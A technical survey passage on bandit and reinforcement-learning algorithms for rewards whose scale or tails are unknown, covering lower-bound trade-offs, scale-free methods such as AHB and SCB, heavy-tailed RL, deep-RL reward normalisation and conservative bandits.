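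Computing D_inf looks difficult, since it involves every possible alternative distribution. Honda and Takemura show that it equals the maximum, over a single number ν between 0 and 1/(1 − μ), of the average of

ln(1 − (X − μ)ν)

over the observed rewards X. The logarithm also dampens extreme losses. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, a loss of a million contributes only about 14.5 to the average.

The expected regret of IMED is the sum of Δ ln T/D_inf over the worse arms, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. This matches the classical lower bound. The result requires the average of e^(λX), where X is the reward, to be finite for all λ close enough to zero. Since rewards can't exceed 1, this only restricts the losses, whose probability has to fall at least exponentially with their size. The condition allows losses such as exponentially distributed delays, but not delays whose probability falls only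 as a power of their length.

The learner doesn't need to know how fast the tail falls. The best arm may start with a run of huge losses that drags its average far down, and the proof uses the condition to show that this seldom lasts long. Honda and Takemura conjecture that it would be enough for the mean of some fixed power of the rewards, the square or higher, to be finite. Their earlier paper, *Finite-time Regret Bound of a Bandit Algorithm for the Semi-bounded Support Model* (Honda and Takemura, 2012), analysed a predecessor of IMED under the same kind of condition and proved a regret bound with a slightly larger constant in front of the logarithm.

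In simulations with 10,000 runs each, IMED and a variant of KL-UCB had almost the lowest regret on all four test problems. One problem had five sources with exponential delays averaging between 0.2 and 1. IMED also takes less computation, since it calculates D_inf only for the arms that currently look worse, which have few observations.

### Without an upper limit, ln T is out of reach

In the dead-arm example, D_inf is −ln(1 − 0.5/M) when rewards can reach M. If M is unknown, the learner must allow for every finite value. The infimum of the divergence is then zero, so the classical lower bound of ln T/D_inf becomes infinite.

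Hadiji and Stoltz prove that if the upper end of the range is unknown, regret divided by ln T goes to infinity on every bandit with bounded rewards and at least one worse arm. This holds for every strategy that is uniformly fast convergent, meaning that its regret on each bandit with bounded rewards grows more slowly than every positive power of T. Lattimore (2017), in *A Scale Free Algorithm for Stochastic Bandits with Bounded Kurtosis*, had stated a similar result for rewards with light tails and an unknown scale.

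A learner can still achieve regret with a growth rate arbitrarily close to ln T by running UCB with a bonus of √(φ(t)/N). Here φ(t) is a function, such as (ln t)², that grows faster than ln t but more slowly than any power of t. Whatever the true range is, the bonus is eventually large enough, and from then on the usual analysis applies.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. For rewards in a range of width 10, the standard proof requires φ(t) to be at least 50 ln t. With φ(t) = (ln t)², this holds only after about 5 × 10²¹ steps. Until then, the learner may explore too little. If the rewards are large enough, the bonus is negligible and the learner follows the best average so far. Hadiji and Stoltz acknowledge that the method gives up finite-time guarantees.

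### The trade-off between the two guarantees

Their main theorem shows that this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a strategy doesn't know the range [m, M] but guarantees, for every range, every bandit within it and every T, that its regret is at most

(M − m) · Φ(T),

where Φ(T)/T goes to zero. This is a scale-free, distribution-free guarantee. Then on every fixed bandit, the strategy's regret must eventually reach at least about

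(1/16) · (sum of the gaps) · T/Φ(T).

If Φ(T) grows as √T, regret on each fixed bandit with a suboptimal arm also grows at least as fast as √T. For regret on these bandits to grow more slowly, Φ(T) must grow faster than √T.

The proof applies the idea behind the stopping-rule argument with rare rewards to regret instead of the probability of a wrong answer. Take an arm with mean μ and gap Δ, and let N be the number of times the strategy pulls it in T steps.

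1. **Add a rare large payoff.** With probability p, replace the arm's reward by μ + 2Δ/p. This raises the arm's mean by 2Δ, so the arm is now the best by a margin of Δ. Rewards are still bounded, but the upper end of the range is now about 2Δ/p.

2. **Bound the information.** For small p the new payoff lies outside the old range, and each pull contributes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln(1/(1 − p)), which is at most 2p ln 2 when p is at most 1/2. Let f be the expected fraction of steps on which the strategy pulls this arm in the original bandit, and f′ the fraction in the altered one. These fractions can't differ by more than the total information allows, and Hadiji and Stoltz derive from this that

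   (1 − f) ln(1/(1 − f′)) − ln 2 ≤ 2p ln 2 · E[N],

   where E[N] is the expected number of pulls in the original bandit.

3. **Apply the guarantee to the original bandit.** Each pull of the arm loses Δ, so fΔT is at most (M − m)Φ(T). Since Φ(T)/T goes to zero, so does f.

4. **Apply the guarantee to the altered bandit.** Here the strategy loses at least Δ whenever it pulls a different arm, so (1 − f′)ΔT is at most about (2Δ/p)Φ(T). Dividing by ΔT shows that 1 − f′ is at most about 2Φ(T)/(pT).

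5. **Choose p.** With p = 8Φ(T)/T, the bound on 1 − f′ is about 1/4. The left side of the inequality in step 2 is then at least about ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2, so E[N] is at least about 1/(2p), or T/(16Φ(T)).

Each of these pulls loses Δ, and adding up the losses for all worse arms gives the theorem. To meet the guarantee, the strategy has to find the altered arm's payoff, and finding a payoff that occurs with probability p takes on the order of 1/p pulls. The strategy makes the same pulls in the original bandit, where they gain nothing.

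At T = 1,000,000, ln T is 13.8 and √T is 1,000, but the constants also affect how many pulls are required. If Φ(T) were exactly √T, the theorem would require about 62 pulls of each worse arm. Hadiji and Stoltz prove a distribution-free bound for their own algorithm in which Φ(T) is about 12,000 for two arms. With that value, the theorem requires only about 5 pulls, fewer than the 20 that a learner needs in the dead-arm example even when it is given the upper limit of 1. At a trillion steps, the same formulas require about 5,300 pulls without the upper limit and 40 with it.

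The proof never changes the lower end of the range, so the theorem also holds for a learner that knows m but not M. If the learner knows M but not m, both rates are achievable again. IMED has regret of order ln T on a fixed bandit if its condition on losses holds, as it does for all bounded rewards. Hadiji and Stoltz extend another algorithm, INF, to get a scale-free bound of order √(KT).

Variance-based methods such as UCB-V also need to know M, the largest possible reward, because their confidence bounds include a term proportional to it.

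### AHB: forced exploration

Hadiji and Stoltz also give an algorithm that attains the trade-off, AHB (AdaHedge for K-armed bandits with extra exploration).

1. The learner pulls each arm once and records the average reward, C.
2. It keeps an estimated total reward for each arm and assigns each arm a probability proportional to e^(η × estimated total), where η is the learning rate.
3. At step t it picks an arm uniformly at random with probability γ_t, and otherwise picks according to those probabilities.
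4. If it picked an arm that had probability P and received reward y, its estimate for that arm at this step is C + (y − C)/P. For every other arm the estimate is C.
5. It lowers η according to how much the estimates have varied so far.

The estimates in step 4 are right on average. Suppose C = 1 and the learner picks an arm with probability 0.1. If the arm's reward is 3, the learner's estimate is 21 when it picks the arm and 1 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.

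Step 5 makes the algorithm independent of scale. If all rewards were ten times larger, the estimated differences between arms would be ten times larger and η would be ten times smaller, so the learner would make the same choices. Adding a constant to every reward would not change its choices either.

The forced exploration in step 3 decreases as t^(−α), where the parameter α satisfies 1/2 ≤ α < 1. Over T steps, it pulls each arm on the order of T^(1−α) times, and these pulls dominate the long-run regret on a fixed bandit. The distribution-free bound grows as T^α. The product of the two rates is T, as the theorem requires, and the remaining gap to the lower bound is a constant and a factor of ln K. Over a million steps, leaving out constants, both rates are 1,000 for α = 1/2. For α = 3/4, the distribution-free rate is about 31,600 and the fixed-bandit rate is about 32.

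With two arms and α = 1/2, forced exploration alone pulls the worse arm about 1,860 times in a million steps. In the dead-arm example, that is a loss of about 930, whereas a learner given the upper limit of 1 needs about 20 pulls and loses 10.

AHB did better than this suggests in the ten-arm experiments. Its regret relative to the scale was the same at every scale, and lower than that of UCB with the correct range in every setting. A version of UCB that used the range of the rewards seen so far behaved much like UCB with the correct range, although Hadiji and Stoltz couldn't prove a matching guarantee for it. But none of these bandits had a rare large payoff, which is the case that makes the problem hard. In the high-variance version, about 12% of the best arm's rewards equalled the largest possible reward, so the learner would see the full range almost immediately.

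### What can replace the upper limit

Any substitute for M has to stop the probability p in the proof from shrinking towards zero. Knowing the shape of the reward distributions can do this. Suppose every arm's rewards are spread evenly over some unknown interval. An arm that has only produced rewards between 0 and 1 could have a mean of 0.75 if its interval ran from 0 to 1.5, but then a third of its rewards would exceed 1. Over a million steps, about 34 pulls with no reward above 1 are enough to rule this out. Lattimore lists this case and normally distributed rewards with unknown variance among those where regret of order ln T is possible without a known scale. Both results are due to Cowan and Katehakis.

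Most real rewards don't follow such a formula. Lattimore instead assumes a known limit κ on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a reward's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are, and it doesn't change if all rewards are multiplied by the same number. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one.

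The arm that pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 has a kurtosis of about 1,000, and rarer versions have higher kurtosis. A known limit on kurtosis therefore excludes those versions, as a limit on the mean squared reward does, but the kurtosis limit doesn't depend on the reward's units.

Lattimore's algorithm is a form of UCB that estimates both the mean and the variance optimistically. Since a few outliers can distort an ordinary average, it divides an arm's rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The limit on kurtosis determines how far the estimated variance can be from the true one. The regret is at most a constant times the sum over worse arms of

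Δ(κ − 1 + σ²/Δ²) · ln T,

where σ² is the arm's variance. The term with κ pays for ruling out rare payoffs, and Lattimore shows that it is nearly unavoidable for arms whose own kurtosis is well below the limit.

The constants are large, as Lattimore acknowledges. In the algorithm as stated, an arm's score stays infinite until its number of pulls reaches 192(κ − 1) multiplied by a logarithmic term, which is about 30 after a million steps. That requires about 11,700 pulls per arm for κ = 3 and nearly six million for κ = 1,000.

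Hadiji and Stoltz object that bounded rewards can have arbitrarily high kurtosis. For example, an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of about a million, though its rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Hadiji and Stoltz consider an unknown range a more natural assumption than a limit on kurtosis. A limit on kurtosis is still prior knowledge about rare events, and a learner can't verify it from a sample in which those events haven't occurred.

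### Known and unknown moments

Another substitute is a limit u on the average of |X|^r for some r above 1 and at most 2. With r = 2 this is the mean squared reward, which Agrawal and colleagues used to make a stopping rule possible. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, describe the standard result for regret, which Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published in 2013. If the learner knows r and u, its regret on a fixed bandit is on the order of the sum over worse arms of

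(u/Δ)^(1/(r−1)) · ln T,

and its distribution-free regret grows as (uT)^(1/r), up to logarithmic factors. Rewards don't have to be bounded in either direction.

For r = 2, these are the familiar ln T and √T rates. Heavier tails make the problem harder. With u = 1 and a gap of 0.1, lowering r from 2 to 1.5 raises the factor in front of ln T from 10 to 100, and raises the distribution-free rate at a million steps from 1,000 to 10,000.

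Genalti and colleagues study learners that don't know r or u. Ashutosh and colleagues had shown in 2021 that regret of order ln T is impossible in this setting, so Genalti and colleagues focus on the distribution-free rate. If r is 2 and only u is unknown, then for any two values u and u′ there are two bandits, one for each value, and every algorithm exceeds the ideal rate on at least one of them by a factor on the order of (u′/u)^(1/4). When u′ is 10,000 times u, (u′/u)^(1/4) is 10. Since u′ can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can match the ideal rate for every u.

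When only r is unknown, the excess on some bandit is at least on the order of T^(1/16). At a million steps, T^(1/16) is only about 2.4, so not knowing r matters less in practice than one might expect from the theorem.

AHB has a √T guarantee relative to the range of rewards, without being given that range. This is consistent with the result about u because the two guarantees measure regret in different units, the range for AHB and the square root of the mean squared reward for the other. If an arm gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, the range is 1,000 wide, but the square root of the mean squared reward is only about 32. A guarantee relative to the range therefore allows about 30 times as much regret on such a bandit.

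To recover the ideal rates, Genalti and colleagues adopt an assumption that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022. For every threshold b ≥ 0, the best arm's rewards X with |X| > b must contribute zero or less to its mean, so large losses must at least offset any large gains on average.

Their algorithm, AdaR-UCB, averages an arm's rewards after setting to zero any whose absolute value exceeds a cut-off. Under the assumption, this can't lower the best arm's expected average, so the estimate remains optimistic without a correction that depends on r or u. The learner pulls each selected arm twice, using one reward to set the cut-off and the other to estimate the mean, so that the cut-off doesn't depend on the rewards being averaged. Both regret bounds then nearly match those for known r and u.

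One extra term in the bounds is inversely proportional to the probability that an arm's reward isn't exactly zero. The algorithm needs enough non-zero rewards from an arm to set a cut-off, and it gives the arm an infinite score until it has them, so it would never stop pulling an arm whose reward is always zero. Genalti and colleagues point out that the term is harmless for continuous distributions, where a reward of exactly zero has probability zero, but they don't know whether it can be avoided in general.

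They describe the assumption as the only one in the literature that doesn't depend on r or u, and it excludes the altered bandits in the lower-bound proofs, whose best arm has a rare large gain. But it also contains information about the upper end. With b = 0, it rules out every problem in which some arm has a positive mean reward. Rewards that never exceed zero always satisfy it. For other rewards, someone would first have to subtract a large enough constant, and choosing that constant requires an upper limit on how good the best arm can be.

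## 2021–2026: Unknown reward scale in Markov decision processes

URMAX can learn in an MDP without knowing R_max, but its guarantee doesn't limit how much reward it loses while learning. In *Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave what they describe as the first regret bounds for MDPs in which the learner has no information about the scale of the losses. They extended a new bandit algorithm, Scale Clipping Bound (SCB), to MDPs.

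Both algorithms are for adversarial problems, in which an adversary chooses the losses in each round and may base them on the learner's earlier actions. A reward is a negative loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single arm (or, in an MDP, the best single policy) over the same rounds. The scale ℓ_∞ is the largest absolute value of any loss that occurs, including losses of arms the learner didn't play.

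### Scale Clipping Bound

SCB keeps a clipping threshold C, which starts at 0. With n arms, round t proceeds as follows.

1. The learner computes a probability for each arm. It chooses the probabilities that minimise its estimated total loss so far plus a penalty for favouring some arms over others. A higher learning rate η makes the penalty weaker.
2. It mixes in some uniformly random exploration, so that every arm has a probability of at least β/n, and draws an arm. The exploration rate β is n/(2n + √(nt)).
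3. It clips the observed loss to the range from −C to C.
4. It adds C, which puts the result between 0 and 2C, and divides by the probability with which it drew the arm. This is its estimate of that arm's loss. For every other arm the estimate is 0.
5. If the loss was larger than C in absolute value, the new threshold is twice that absolute value. The learner then sets η for the next round to 1/(2C√(t + 1)).

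Suppose C is 6 and the learner draws an arm with probability 0.5. If the loss is −5, the learner shifts it to 1 and records an estimate of 2. If the loss is 40, the learner clips it to 6, shifts it to 12 and records an estimate of 24. The next threshold is then 80.

The learner clips the loss of 40 at the old threshold because it chose its learning rate for losses of at most 6. Every loss in the estimates is therefore within the limit the learner used to set its learning rate, so the usual analysis for bounded losses applies to the clipped losses. The shift makes the estimates non-negative, which that analysis requires, and doesn't favour any arm because it adds C to every arm's loss on average. As with AHB, multiplying all losses by the same number doesn't change the learner's choices.

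### How exploration limits the clipping error

Clipping discards part of a large loss, and the adversary could put large losses on an arm that the learner rarely plays. Forced exploration limits how long those losses can go unobserved.

Consider all losses between 500 and 1,000, and suppose the threshold is still below 1,000. Once the learner plays an arm with such a loss, the threshold rises to at least 1,000, and the learner never clips a loss of that size again. Whenever an arm has such a loss, the learner plays that arm with probability at least β/n. On average, at most n/β rounds with such losses can therefore occur before the learner finds one. Each of these rounds adds at most 2,000 to the regret. Losses between 250 and 500 add at most half as much, losses between 125 and 250 a quarter, and so on, so all sizes together add at most twice as much as the largest size. In general the clipping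 error is at most

8ℓ_∞ · (2n + √(nT)).

With two arms and a million rounds, β falls to 0.14% and n/β is about 1,400. More exploration would reveal large losses sooner, but random pulls also add loss. At a constant rate β, exploration adds loss on the order of βT and clipping adds loss on the order of n/β, both in units of ℓ_∞. The two are equal when β = √(n/T), where each is √(nT).

The expected regret of SCB is on the order of ℓ_∞(n + √(nT)), which matches the best possible rate up to a constant. The bound for AHB has an extra factor of √(ln n), and Hadiji and Stoltz had asked whether an algorithm could avoid it. SCB avoids it by using a different penalty in step 1. The gain is small, since the factor is only about 2.1 for 100 arms. A variant, SCB-IX, is the first scale-free bandit algorithm with a bound that holds with high probability rather than only on average.

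SCB's bound depends on the size of the losses, not the width of their range. If all losses lie between 1,000 and 1,001, ℓ_∞ is 1,001, although choosing the wrong arm increases the loss by at most 1. The learner can fix this by subtracting the first loss it observes from all later ones, much as AHB subtracts the average of its first rewards. The resulting differences are no larger in size than the width of the range.

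### One large loss

The learner doesn't need to know ℓ_∞, but ℓ_∞ still multiplies the whole bound. In an earlier paper, *Improved Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits with Unbounded Losses* (2023), Chen and Zhang point out that a single outlier can add its own size times √(nT) to such a bound. For example, suppose there are two arms and a million rounds, and every loss lies between 0 and 1 except for one loss of 1,000. Even with a leading constant of 1, that one loss raises the bound from about 1,400 to 1.4 million. The bound is then useless, because the learner can't lose more than about 1,001,000 in total.

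The outlier does less damage if the learner sees the losses of all arms after each round. *Scale Free Adversarial Multi Armed Bandits* (2021), by Putta and Agrawal, quotes a bound for this easier problem that grows with the square root of the sum of each round's largest squared loss. In the example, the outlier raises that sum from one million to two million and the bound by only 41%. The paper also gives bandit bounds that adapt to the size of individual losses. According to Chen and Zhang, the paper's worst-case bound grows with the number of arms, n, instead of √n, so with 100 arms it is ten times larger.

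Algorithms whose regret bounds depend on the variance of the actual losses still need a valid upper limit L on those losses, so they do not solve the problem of unknown scale. Their regret bounds also include a burn-in term that grows with L. Chen and Zhang call these algorithms scale-adaptive to distinguish them from scale-free ones.

Suppose a bound has the form σ√(SAT) + L·S²A, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses and L is the assumed limit on their size. With ten states, two actions, σ = 1 and L = 1,000, the second term is 200,000, and the first term takes two billion steps to match it. Setting L too high therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound, but the bound no longer holds if L is too low. A scale-free algorithm avoids both problems, but a single actual loss of 1,000 multiplies its entire bound, even if the variance is small.

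### SCB-RL and states that are hard to reach

In a bandit, the learner can play any arm in any round, but in an MDP it may take a long and unlikely path to reach a state, so random actions may never reveal how large the losses there are. Chen and Zhang's algorithm for MDPs, SCB-RL, first learns how to reach each state. It is designed for MDPs with episodes of H steps and unknown transition probabilities, where the learner sees only the losses along its own path.

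For each state in turn, the learner ignores the actual losses and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching that state. It runs Monotonic Value Propagation on this reward for a number of episodes and keeps the resulting policies for exploration. In the main phase, it follows a policy-learning algorithm for bounded losses, occasionally mixes in the exploration policies, and clips and shifts losses as in SCB.

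Some states may remain too hard to reach, but they matter little. If no policy reaches a state in more than one in 10,000 episodes, ignoring it increases the average loss per episode by at most 2/10,000 of the largest possible loss in that state.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T episodes is at most on the order of

(ℓ_∞,1 + … + ℓ_∞,H) · S^(3/2) · √(AT),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ℓ_∞,h is the largest loss at step h, and S counts the states at all steps together. The learner keeps a separate threshold for each step, so an outlier at one step doesn't inflate the others. With ten steps, one loss of 1,000 and all other losses at most 1, the sum in the formula is 1,009 instead of 10,000.

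The best comparable bound for losses of known range, from Jin and colleagues in 2019, has S in place of S^(3/2). Not knowing the scale therefore increases the bound by a factor of √S, which is 10 with 100 states. This factor comes from the exploration phase and from the states that the learner can't reach reliably during it. With ten states, two actions and a million episodes, the learner explores for about 4,500 episodes per state, ignoring constants, which adds up to 4.5% of the run. If every state is reachable and T is large enough, the learner can stop exploring earlier, which removes the extra factor.

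These formulas omit very large logarithmic factors. The proof requires each exploration policy to reach its state at least half as often as the best possible policy. The lemma that establishes this requires about 2.6 × 10¹³ exploration episodes per state for the same problem with five steps per episode, δ = 0.05 and a leading constant of 1. SCB-RL shows that √T regret is possible without knowing the reward scale, but its guarantee does not apply to runs of realistic length.

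### Random losses with an unknown range

An adversary may draw losses from fixed distributions, so SCB-RL's bound also holds in an ordinary MDP with random rewards in an unknown range. The bound doesn't improve there, even though the problem is easier. The trade-off that Hadiji and Stoltz proved for bandits applies here too, so a learner with such a guarantee can't also have regret of order ln T on each fixed problem.

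A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no regret algorithm designed for MDPs with random transitions and random rewards in an unknown range.

The closest result predates this period and concerns planning. In *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019) study a learner that can query a simulator n times and must then recommend one action. The learner doesn't know the range of the rewards or of the noise, but an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. An earlier algorithm, OLOP, must be given both ranges. It can fail if the given ranges are too narrow, and it wastes queries if they are too wide.

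The new algorithm, PlaTγPOOS, ranks action sequences instead of using upper limits. The version without noise examines the sequences one length at a time. At each length h, it extends only those with the highest discounted reward so far. The number it extends is proportional to 1/h. With n = 1,000, it extends up to 133 sequences of length 1, 13 of length 10 and one of length 133. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged. Because the quota at each length is fixed, the algorithm doesn't have to determine whether an unexplored branch could still be better.

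PlaTγPOOS is consistent with the argument against stopping rules because it stops when its budget runs out and doesn't certify that its recommendation is good. Bartlett and colleagues mention two related algorithms, TrailBlazer and StOP, that run until they reach a required accuracy, and both require the ranges as inputs.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Unlike rewards in an unknown range, heavy-tailed rewards may have no largest value, and even their variance may be infinite. As in bandits, a limit u on the average of |X|^r, where X is the reward and 1 < r ≤ 2, can replace the range. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) uses this limit to adapt UCRL2 and Q-learning. It covered unbounded rewards with a known moment limit before Chen and Zhang published what they call the first study of reinforcement learning with unbounded losses.

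UCRL2 fails with heavy-tailed rewards because a few outliers can distort an ordinary average, and a confidence interval that allows for them shrinks too slowly as data accumulate. UCRL2 also raises its required confidence level over time, so the interval eventually widens and the learner acts at random. Heavy-UCRL2 uses a more robust estimate, either a median of block averages or a truncated average. The truncated average replaces the t-th reward with 0 if its absolute value exceeds (ut/ℰ)^(1/r), where ℰ is a logarithmic term. With r = 2, u = 100 and ℰ = 10, the cut-off is about 3 on the first visit, 32 on the hundredth and 316 on the ten-thousandth.

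With diameter D, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of Heavy-UCRL2 is on the order of

DS√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/r)

if the mean rewards differ by at most 1 and the moment limit is 1. The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the rewards. For r below 2 the second term eventually dominates, which reverses the usual situation in which rewards are the easy part. With D = 20, ten states, two actions and r = 1.5, this happens after about three billion steps. Zhuang and Sui also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least the order of (SA)^((r−1)/r) · T^(1/r) on some MDP, so the growth with T is unavoidable.

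Heavy-Q-Learning starts its estimates at H times the largest mean reward, so it must know that mean. Zhuang and Sui write that Heavy-UCRL2 doesn't need this knowledge. That is doubtful for untried actions if the learner knows only a limit on how far rewards stray from their mean, because such a limit gives no information about the mean before the first reward arrives. If an untried action's estimate starts at 0 and the other actions give rewards of about a million, the learner may never try it. A limit u on the mean of |X|^r, where X is the reward, does solve the problem, because it implies that the mean reward can't exceed u^(1/r). With r = 2 and u = 10,000, no mean reward is above 100.

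Zhuang and Sui tested both new algorithms on SixArms and a second small MDP, with infinite-variance noise and 30 runs each. Both collected more reward than ordinary Q-learning and a standard Bayesian method, which did better at first but settled on worse policies. Zhuang and Sui scaled the confidence intervals by tuned factors between 0.01 and 1, so the experiments don't test the algorithms with the constants in the proofs.

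A limit on |X|^r may have to be large even when rewards are easy to learn. An action whose reward is always 100 has a mean squared reward of 10,000, though one try is enough to learn its reward. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, use deviations from the mean instead. For linear MDPs, they estimate rewards by a regression that penalises small errors by their square and large errors only in proportion to their size. The learner estimates how large the deviations are, but it needs to know r and limits on the coefficients that determine mean rewards and moments. With r = 2, finite variance is enough for regret to grow at the same rate as for bounded rewards.

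*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest algorithms, which handle adversarial losses. Their regret is of order T^(1/r) if an adversary chooses the losses and of order ln T or ln²T if the losses come from fixed distributions, and the user doesn't have to specify which case applies. The algorithms set losses above a cut-off to zero, and computing the cut-off requires r and the moment limit.

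When the transitions are unknown, Chen, Liu and colleagues also require that, for every M, the average loss be non-negative after setting losses larger than M to zero. Their algorithm, HT-FTRL-UOB, divides each loss by an overestimate of the probability of reaching that state and taking that action, which pulls the estimated loss towards zero. This makes a positive average loss look smaller, which encourages exploration, but would make an action with a negative average loss look worse than it is. Like the assumption behind AdaR-UCB, the condition rules out positive mean rewards, so it provides information about how good an action can be.

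| Algorithm | Setting | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-UCRL2 | Finite diameter | r and a moment limit |
| Heavy-Q-Learning | Episodes | r, a moment limit and the largest mean reward |
| Heavy-LSVI-UCB (Huang and colleagues) | Linear MDPs, episodes | r, the order of a second moment, and limits on the coefficients for mean rewards and moments |
| HT-FTRL-UOB | Adversarial losses, episodes | r and a moment limit, with non-negative truncated average losses |

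Zhuang and Sui suspected that a learner must know r unless it makes further assumptions. In later work on bandits, *uniINF* (2024) needs neither r nor the moment limit, and *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) proves what any learner must give up if it doesn't know the moment limit. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite parameter-free results only for bandits.

### Clipping and normalisation in deep reinforcement learning

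Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions. Practitioners adjust reward scales mainly to keep training stable, because a step size that works for rewards of 1 can be far too large for rewards of 1,000.

Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 gives a known R_max but changes the problem. Suppose one route in a game gives three rewards of 1 and another gives a single reward of 100. After clipping, the first route is worth 3 and the second is worth 1, so a perfect learner takes the first and scores 97 points less than it could each time. A theorem for bounded rewards would apply to the clipped game but would not guarantee anything about the score in the original one. SCB also clips, but it raises its threshold when a larger loss occurs, which limits the total error.

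Reward clipping still often works on Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* found that it raised the average score considerably, and explains that the design of many of these games favors collecting many rewards, regardless of size.

Zhuang and Sui tested a less drastic version, Heavy-DQN, which sets rewards to zero above a cut-off that rises with the number of visits to similar situations. They added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards in MountainCar, a simple control task. Over 24 runs, Heavy-DQN did better than using either unclipped rewards or the best fixed clipping range, −5 to 5. They tuned a constant in the cut-off for the task, and the regret bounds don't extend to neural networks.

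*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* proposed Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards but rescales the network's training targets to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. The rescaling changes the size of the learning steps but not the objective. On 57 Atari games, 95% of the typical gradient sizes lay between about 1 and 20 with Pop-Art. The same share spanned almost four orders of magnitude with reward clipping, and more than six with neither method. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which advances it to the next level and earns many points.

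*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. On a scale where 100% is human performance, its median score was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with the original ones. Without Pop-Art, the same agent barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and stayed close to 0% with the original ones.

Adaptive scaling doesn't make an agent scale-free in the way SCB is. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards of a simple game, Catch, by 0.001, 1 and 1,000 and trained an agent 12 times at each scale, with and without Pop-Art. At 1,000, the average score was 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without. At 0.001, both agents scored below 0.01, about as badly as random play. A scale-free learner would have done equally well at all three scales. Pop-Art also sets its scale from rewards already received, so its scale gives no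 information about how good an untried action might be.

A third approach applies a function that compresses large values. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach worked much better than Pop-Art on Atari and became the usual choice for unclipped rewards. One such function, symlog, turns x into ln(|x| + 1) and keeps the sign of x, so 10 becomes 2.4 and 1,000 becomes 6.9.

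Compression keeps the order of guaranteed outcomes but can change the order of uncertain ones. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, so its average loss is 50. A network trained to predict the average compressed value would output −0.35, which corresponds to a loss of only 0.41. The agent would then prefer this gamble to a guaranteed loss of 1. It would undervalue a 5% chance of winning 1,000 in the same way.

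DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, avoids this distortion where it matters most, in its predictions of rewards and values. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applies symlog to the agent's numerical observations but uses a different method for these predictions. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of numbers, spaced further apart the further they are from zero, and predicts their weighted average. If it gives −1,000 a probability of 5% and 0 the rest, it predicts −50, as it should. The largest number in the set still limits the returns that the agent can predict, much as V_max does, but because of the spacing, adding a few numbers can raise that limit a thousandfold.

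## 2016–2026: Keeping safety constraints while rewards and costs are unknown

If gains and losses are combined into a single total, a learner may accept harm in exchange for enough reward. In a constrained MDP, each action produces a reward and a separate cost. The learner must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below a limit τ. For example, a delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a person, with a limit of 2.

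The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so single episodes may exceed it. If the limit is 2, a fast route costs 4, and a slow one costs nothing, the robot earns the most reward within the limit by taking the fast route half the time. Half of its episodes then cost twice the limit.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Algorithms that have to stay within the cost limit during learning overestimate costs while remaining optimistic about rewards. They do this because a learner discovers both an overestimated reward and an underestimated cost by trying the action, which incurs the cost.

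A learner that overestimates costs avoids policies that are safe, and so never collects the data that would correct its estimates. At the start, any untried policy might exceed the limit, so a purely pessimistic learner would do nothing. It needs at least one policy known to be safe, with a cost far enough below the limit to leave room for trying others.

### Conservative bandits

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The current website is the baseline arm of a bandit, with a mean reward of μ₀. After every round t, the sum of the mean rewards of the arms played so far must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is the fraction of revenue the company can afford to lose. The learner's budget is the amount by which the sum exceeds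 this minimum.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats three steps.

1. The learner finds the arm that UCB would play.
2. It calculates the smallest budget it could have after playing that arm, using a lower confidence bound for every arm other than the baseline.
3. If this budget isn't negative, the learner plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

For an untried arm, the lower confidence bound is the lowest possible mean reward. Wu and colleagues assume means between 0 and 1, so this bound is 0. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, and playing an arm with a mean of 0 would subtract 0.45. The learner therefore plays the baseline nine times before it first tries another arm. The table shows how long it would wait under the same rule if means could be below 0.

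| Lowest mean reward the learner allows for | Baseline rounds before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| −1 | 29 |
| −10 | 209 |
| −1,000 | 20,009 |

Without a lower limit on rewards, the learner would never try another arm, and the value of that limit determines when it can begin exploring. In the bandit problems of Hadiji and Stoltz, where only regret counted, the lower limit hardly mattered and the difficulty came from the upper limit.

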